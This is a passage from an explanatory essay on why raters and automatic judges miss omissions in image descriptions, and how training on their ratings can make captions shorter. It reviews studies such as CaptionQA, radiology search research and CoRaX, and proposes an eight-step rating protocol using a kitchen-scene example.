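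The researchers also tried having the judge give each caption a single score from 0 to 10, which is closer to the way many human raters work. Hallucinations fell quickly, but captions became shorter and left out more. On *CAPability*, the benchmark built on annotated visual elements, the average F1 fell from 69.5 before this training to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption and 65.8 when it did not.

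Missed omissions could explain why the judge without a reference did more damage, but they aren't the only reason for the trade-off. The instructions for both versions told the judge to penalise hallucination more than omission, which raises the threshold even if the judge notices everything.

Some developers now reward completeness separately. Tang and colleagues use their two ratios as two rewards, and *BalCapRL* (2026) rewards precision and recall measured against a reference caption. *BalCapRL* adds that correctness and completeness aren't enough, because a caption can be correct without being useful. A separate reward for recall removes the need for raters to notice omissions, but only for facts in the reference.

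### Can a description replace its image?

Another way to find omissions is to check which questions a reader can't answer from the description. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The questions come from lists of useful information for four kinds of image: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages, and scenes for robots and other embodied AI. A vision-language model describes the image, and a text-only model then answers the questions from the description alone.

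The text-only model can usually choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which separates missing information from wrong information. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. For a question with $K$ possible answers, "cannot answer" scores $1/K+0.05$, or 0.30 if there are four. With four answers, including a detail therefore raises the score on average if the detail has more than a 30% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues say their scoring favours precision, but this threshold is still well below the 0.5 in the first table, because a question can expose any omission it covers.

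GPT-5 answered almost 98% of the questions correctly when given the image, and about nine percentage points fewer when it had only its own description. Accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points for the strongest proprietary models and by 11 to 32 points for open ones. These were 2025 models, so current ones may lose less. False statements in the descriptions account for part of the gap, but the descriptions evidently also left out a good deal that the models could detect in the images.

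Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were about one point apart when they answered from the images, but 17 points apart when descriptions replaced the images. Models can therefore be similarly good at recognising things but differ a lot in how much they mention, and training on ratings could change what a model mentions without affecting what it can recognise. *CaptionQA* doesn't compare models before and after such training, so it can't show whether ratings caused the difference.

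Increasing description length from about 21 words to about 317 raised scores by an average of 34 points, but increasing it further to 471 words added only 0.35 points.

### Why a benchmark can hide the loss

If the people who label a benchmark check descriptions the same way as the raters who supplied the training data, they will miss the same omissions. The kitchen description has two false claims and ten omissions. Suppose training makes the model drop both false claims and four true ones. The new description has no false claims, but it has 16 omissions, because it now also leaves out the four true details, the kettle's colour and the number of cups, the last two of which the false claims had got wrong.

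With the same costs as before ($c=2$, $m=1$), and raters who detect 80% of false statements and 20% of omissions, the totals are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cost of all errors | 2 × 2 + 10 = 14 | 16 |
| Cost of the errors raters detect | 3.2 + 2 = 5.2 | 3.2 |

The description has become worse, but the errors measured by the benchmark would fall by more than a third. Collecting more labels of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around this wrong result without correcting it.

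Automatic judges can have the same weakness. When *ClaimDiff-RL* removed the human reference caption, its judge found 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer missing facts in the same model's captions. The new prompt also told the judge to ignore minor background details, so not all of the missing facts it left unreported were oversights.

Human experts confirmed 87% of about 300 labels from the judge with a reference. But they checked only the errors the judge had listed, so this figure measures the judge's precision, not how many omissions it missed.

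*CaptionQA* avoids much of this problem because its questions come from the image rather than the description being tested. It still can't detect omissions its questions don't cover. Lee's list of object categories is narrower and can't record, for example, whether a pan is smoking.

### The omissions that matter most

The threshold multiplies the penalty for an omission by the chance that a rater detects it, so an omission that nobody notices has no effect on training, however dangerous it is. The worst omissions are of hazards that raters tend to overlook and the reader can't discover in time, such as a smoking pan, a car blocking the pavement or a staircase without a handrail.

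The largest losses in *CaptionQA* were in scenes for embodied AI, where a reader may have to act on the description. GPT-5 lost 14 points there and 5 on shopping pages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 29 and 9. Longer descriptions helped less with these scenes than with documents and shopping pages, because details about the activity and the task were still missing. The benchmark counts all questions equally, so it doesn't show how many of the missing details were dangerous to omit.

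When raters only choose between two descriptions, a vote decided by the smoking pan counts the same as one decided by the kettle's colour. Most kitchen photographs have a kettle or something like it, and very few have a pan on fire. Even if raters noticed every hazard, votes about them would be a tiny part of the training data unless someone added more photographs of hazards.

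## Which ways of organising the check reduce missed omissions?

Raters can miss the smoking pan for several reasons, and each procedure below addresses only some of them. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than checking image descriptions, and most of the research on captions is about false statements rather than omissions.

### Looking before reading

One easy change is to hide the description until the rater has looked at the photograph and listed what the reader needs to know. The rater then checks the description for each item on the list. Because the rater makes the list before seeing the description, the text can't influence where they look in the photograph while making it.

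No experiment seems to have tested whether this helps raters find omissions. In the letter experiments, a colour preview weakened confirmatory search, but those students weren't deciding what mattered in a scene, so the result is only loosely comparable.

Cen and colleagues do something similar with video captions. Before a model drafts a caption, trained annotators label the video using more than 200 defined features, about 150 of which concern the camera's movement or setup. A program turns the labels into instructions for the model. If a video has no clear subject, for example, the instructions are to describe the surroundings and say that there is no main subject.

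The project's annotators rated these drafts out of 5 for different aspects of the video. The drafts averaged 4.5 for camera work, while none of the eight existing datasets they examined scored above 3.2. The gap is consistent with the labels helping, but the datasets contain different videos, and Cen and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly. A fair test would compare drafts of the same videos with and without the labels.

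A list made in advance can also narrow the rater's attention. A rater who has listed seven things may tick off all seven and feel finished, even though the photograph contains an eighth.

### Going through the picture in pieces

Dividing the photograph into regions and inspecting each one gives raters a reason to look at details they might otherwise overlook, such as a stove that the description doesn't mention.

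Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, tested a very fast version of this. Students looked for Waldo, a small figure, in crowded *Where's Waldo?* drawings, half of which contained him. Sometimes they saw the whole scene for 2.4 seconds. At other times they saw it in 16 pieces, shown one after another in the middle of the screen for 0.15 seconds each, so the total viewing time was the same.

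| | Found Waldo | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Waldo experiment: whole scene | 50% | 10% | 39 points |
| First Waldo experiment: pieces in the centre | 65% | 17% | 49 points |
| Later experiment: whole scene | 68% | 7% | 61 points |
| Later experiment: pieces in the centre | 78% | 13% | 65 points |
| Later experiment: pieces in their original positions | 51% | 18% | 32 points |

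Students found Waldo more often when the pieces of the scene appeared in the centre, but they also reported him more often when he wasn't there. In the first experiment, their ability to tell scenes with Waldo from scenes without him, $d'$, rose from 1.05 to 1.40, so they weren't just saying yes more often. In the later experiment, the advantage was much smaller after subtracting false alarms. When the pieces appeared one after another in their original positions, students had to follow them across the screen and did worse than with the whole scene.

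Diaz and colleagues conclude that showing pieces in the centre helps because people waste less time moving their eyes. If so, it may not help raters much, since they usually have minutes instead of seconds. In a pilot study, 12 people searched whole images for as long as they wanted, took 4.2 seconds on average and found 88% of the targets. The students also knew exactly what Waldo looked like, while raters don't know in advance what has been omitted.

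A slower version would suit the kitchen image better. The rater could look at the stove, the worktop, the table and the floor in turn, and write down anything important before moving on. Nobody appears to have tested this on captions, and there is some reason to doubt it would help. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports experiments in which showing people the parts of a display they hadn't inspected didn't reliably improve their accuracy.

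Raters working by region would also give a blank wall as much attention as the stove, and they could miss things that cross a boundary between regions. A rater might notice a child in one region and a pan handle in the next without noticing that the child is reaching for the handle. A final look at the whole photograph should help raters catch what crosses a boundary.

### Checklists and taught routines

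A checklist can remind raters to look for a particular kind of thing and make clear that it is worth reporting. In the radiology study with the breast mass, far fewer radiologists missed the mass when it was on a list of possible findings, although the list may not fully explain the difference.

Other results from radiology are less encouraging. Berbaum's group tested a checklist for chest X-rays in 2006 and found that it didn't prevent satisfaction of search. In 2017, van Geel and colleagues taught final-year medical students to view chest X-rays systematically. The students became more systematic, but they didn't look at more of the image or find more abnormalities. Evidently, inspecting an image in a fixed order doesn't guarantee that people recognise what they look at.

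Checklists direct attention just as descriptions do, because people look for what the list names. A broad item such as "hazards" covers the smoking pan, but people searching for broad categories miss many examples. A specific item such as "anything burning or smoking" is easier to apply, but a list of such items would have to be very long to cover every kitchen. A sensible checklist would use specific items for the few omissions that could hurt someone and broad items for the rest.

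Practice with feedback might help raters apply the broad items. Raters rarely learn what they have missed, but Cen and colleagues' trainees can see which omissions they overlooked by critiquing 100 practice captions and comparing their critiques with ones experts have already written. This training is expensive because a new annotator typically needs one and a half to three months of it, all paid. The project accepted only about 3% of more than 600 applicants, so its results may reflect selection as much as training.

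### A second rater

If each rater notices a given omission with probability $d$, and raters notice it independently of one another, the chance that at least one of $n$ raters notices it is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

If each rater independently has a 20% chance of noticing an omission ($d$ = 0.2), two raters would find 36% of the omissions and five would find 67%. These figures assume that the project keeps every omission that any rater reports. If it kept only those reported by a majority of the five, it would catch 6%.

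Real raters probably aren't independent, because omissions that one person overlooks tend to be hard for others to notice too. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of noticing each of five omissions in the kitchen and no chance of noticing the other five. The average chance is still 20%, but five raters would now find only 46% of the ten on average, and no number of raters could find more than half. It may therefore be better to have the second rater work differently, for example by starting from the photograph if the first started from the text. Keeping every report also means keeping many trivial ones, so someone has to decide which matter for the description's purpose.

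Cen and colleagues have a second reviewer look at the first annotator's critique and the revised caption, then correct any remaining errors. This review isn't independent, so by analogy with satisfaction of report in radiology, the reviewer could miss the same omissions as the first annotator.

However, the pay scheme gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. Annotators earn $30 per set of ten videos, plus a $5 bonus for high accuracy and minus up to $15 for errors. Reviewers earn $15 to $35 per set, depending on how much the annotator got wrong. A manager also checks some of the reviewers' work at random.

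To measure the effect of this review, the researchers trained one model on the critiques and captions collected before it and another on those collected after it. They then tested how often each model scored the corrected version of a caption higher than the original draft.

| Material used for training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Human critiques after the second review | 89.8% |
| Human critiques before the second review | 73.1% |
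| Reviewed critiques with a needed correction removed | 56.6% |
| Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the video and the draft | 62.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The second review made a large difference, though part of it may be because the test captions went through the same review. The third row shows how much worse a model can do when critiques are incomplete. A removed correction could have been about a false statement or an omission, so the table doesn't show how many omissions the reviewers caught.

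The procedure takes about 15 minutes per video, the same time crowdworkers took to write captions from scratch, and the final captions are almost four times as long. The project's own annotators rated those captions 5.0 out of 5 on every aspect. The score would still be 5.0 if these raters overlooked the same details as the annotators and reviewers who produced the captions.

A trusted reference description avoids some of this difficulty. When art history students in Ananthram and colleagues' study had an expert's description beside the model's, they found nearly all the omissions that the expert had marked. But someone has to write the reference first, and a project that already has a good description of every image has little need for a model's. Writing references for a small sample, and using them to find out what raters miss, is more practical. Even then, raters may treat the reference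 as complete and stop looking for anything it leaves out.

### Comparing several descriptions

A second description that mentions the smoking pan turns the omission into a claim that the rater can check.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) studied comparisons between descriptions with 15 blind and low-vision people, who couldn't check the images by eye. Each person heard descriptions of nine images and had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. For some images they had a single description. For others they had a list of nine, three from each of three models. For the rest, another model combined the nine into one description and summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

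| | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims flagged correctly | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged wrongly | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating for reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The remaining flags were for opinions and irrelevant comments. People became more sceptical when they could compare descriptions, but these are counts of flags, not detection rates. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors, so there was more to flag.

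The study doesn't support a secondary account's claim that people often recognised omissions only when descriptions differed, because the researchers didn't count omissions as errors. They even classified the comment "I feel like something's missing" as irrelevant. With a single description, lack of detail was the most common reason for flagging something (13 of 24 flags). One participant noticed that a description of medication left out the dose and ingredients, which she wanted to know. She could notice this without a second description because she already knew what a medicine label should tell her.

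One participant did find an omission by comparing descriptions from different models. Only one model mentioned that a dragonfly in a photograph was out of focus, and he said he would probably have missed this if he had used ChatGPT alone.

Comparison can also make people distrust a detail that most descriptions wrongly omit. Another participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some models had mentioned it. If eight descriptions of the kitchen leave out the smoke and one includes it, a blind reader might conclude that the smoke is a mistake. Sighted raters can check the photograph, so comparison should be safer for them than for these participants, provided they do so instead of siding with the majority.

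Comparing descriptions doesn't reveal an omission they all share. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures of people. The models either refused to describe a person's appearance or described it vaguely, so their descriptions didn't differ much. Nine answers from three models can seem independent but all omit the same detail. A description by a person, or by a model with different instructions, may be more useful than another answer from the same model.

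Reading nine descriptions is also a lot of work. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list contained too much information, and 11 preferred the summary to every other format. A summary helps people find omissions only if the model writing it keeps details that appear in just one of the descriptions.

### Critics that point to errors

Another way to save effort is to have a model criticise the description before the rater sees it. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests whether models can explain what is wrong with a one-sentence caption and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it. The test has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images, and human annotators supplied the correct explanations and boxes.

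The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the human's box by the total area the two covered. The loosest standard required a score of 0.3, which two boxes of equal size reach when slightly less than half of each overlaps the other. GPT-5 met this standard 34.1% of the time, and a model that the researchers trained on their own data met it 42.6% of the time. GPT-5 did better at explaining errors, averaging 70 out of 100, but GPT-5 also assigned those scores. It averaged only 58 on sentences with nothing wrong, perhaps because it objected to some of them.

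Newer models may locate false statements more accurately, but that wouldn't solve the problem of omissions. Gao and colleagues classify errors by type, such as colour, location and quantity, but have no category for something the caption leaves out. They also didn't test whether the boxes help human raters.

A box around the kettle would show the rater where to look and could save time. The rater might use the time saved to check the rest of the kitchen, or might just finish sooner. Radiologists who received an AI-prefilled form finished sooner than those who filled in a blank one. A critic could also make raters focus even more on the claims in the text, and if it doesn't mention the stove, they might assume that nothing there needs attention.

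### Software that suggests what is missing

*Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise to Improve Detection* describes a system that looks for omissions directly. Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise to Improve Detection*, call it CoRaX. After a radiologist has read a chest X-ray and written a report, one program lists the abnormalities it detects in the image and another lists those mentioned in the report. If $M$ is the first set and $R$ the second, the suggestions are

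$$M\setminus R,$$

which means everything in $M$ that isn't in $R$. The system then uses a recording of the radiologist's gaze to estimate where each missing finding is.

The researchers tested CoRaX only on simulated misses, which they created by deleting findings from radiologists' reports, either at random or by choosing findings labelled "uncertain". CoRaX suggested 71 of the 93 findings deleted at random (76%) and 115 of the 146 uncertain ones (79%). It made nine false suggestions in the first test and ten in the second. The success rates in the paper's abstract, 21.3% and 34.6%, are lower because the researchers divided the successes by all 332 findings, including those they had not deleted.

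These results probably make the task look easier than it is. The radiologists had noticed the deleted findings, so their gaze may have lingered in the right places. Someone who misses an abnormality may never look at it, which would give the system less gaze data to work with. The tests covered only five kinds of abnormality, and no radiologist judged the suggestions. Awasthi and colleagues counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the original report, so a suggestion that identified a finding the original radiologist had missed would count as false.

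The same subtraction would work on captions. If a detector finds a pan that the description doesn't mention, the software can suggest adding it. But it would also suggest adding the taps, the skirting board and any visible spoons. Unlike the five abnormalities, which are all worth a radiologist's attention, most objects in a kitchen don't belong in a description. If the text already mentions the pan, the detector would also have to recognise the smoke for the software to suggest anything useful.

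CoRaX makes suggestions only after the radiologist has finished, a feature worth copying. A rater who saw the software's list first might treat it as complete, as people with automation bias do with other machine findings.

### A protocol for the kitchen

In the steps below, the rater looks at the photograph before getting any help from text or software. Nobody seems to have tested the steps as a sequence, and a step marked "tested" in the last column did not necessarily reduce missed omissions.

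| Step | In the kitchen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose and give a short checklist | The reader is a blind person about to walk in, so the list includes heat, smoke and obstacles | Tested on another task: mixed results in radiology |
| 2. Hide the description and list what matters | The rater writes "smoking pan", "four cups" and "blue kettle" | Untested |
| 3. Inspect each region, then the whole picture | The rater looks at the stove even if nothing there has stood out | Tested on another task: only at high speed, with a known target |
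| 4. Show the description and look for each listed item | The text doesn't mention the pan, so the rater marks an omission | Tested on captions: with an expert's text instead of the rater's list, and no comparison group |
| 5. Check the description's claims | The rater corrects the kettle's colour and the number of cups | Tested on captions: for false statements |
| 6. Compare it with a description from a different source | The other text mentions a chair in the doorway, and the rater checks the photograph | Tested on captions: with blind and low-vision people, for unreliable claims |
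| 7. Show software suggestions | The software suggests a glass near the edge of the table | Tested on another task: with simulated misses |
| 8. Have a second rater repeat steps 2 to 4 independently, then combine the lists | The second rater adds a wet patch on the floor | Untested: the video project's reviewers saw the first annotator's work |

Step 2 should come before step 4 because the rater can't forget the description after reading it. The second rater shouldn't see the first rater's list, because they couldn't forget that either. When the raters combine their lists, they should keep an important omission even if only one of them noticed it, after checking that the omitted detail is in the photograph.

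Eight steps are too many to apply to every description in a large project. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 need only one rater and no extra software, so a project could use them routinely and keep the other four for a random sample and for images where an omission could put someone in danger. Choosing those images by looking for hazards in the descriptions would miss cases like the kitchen, whose description gives no sign of one.
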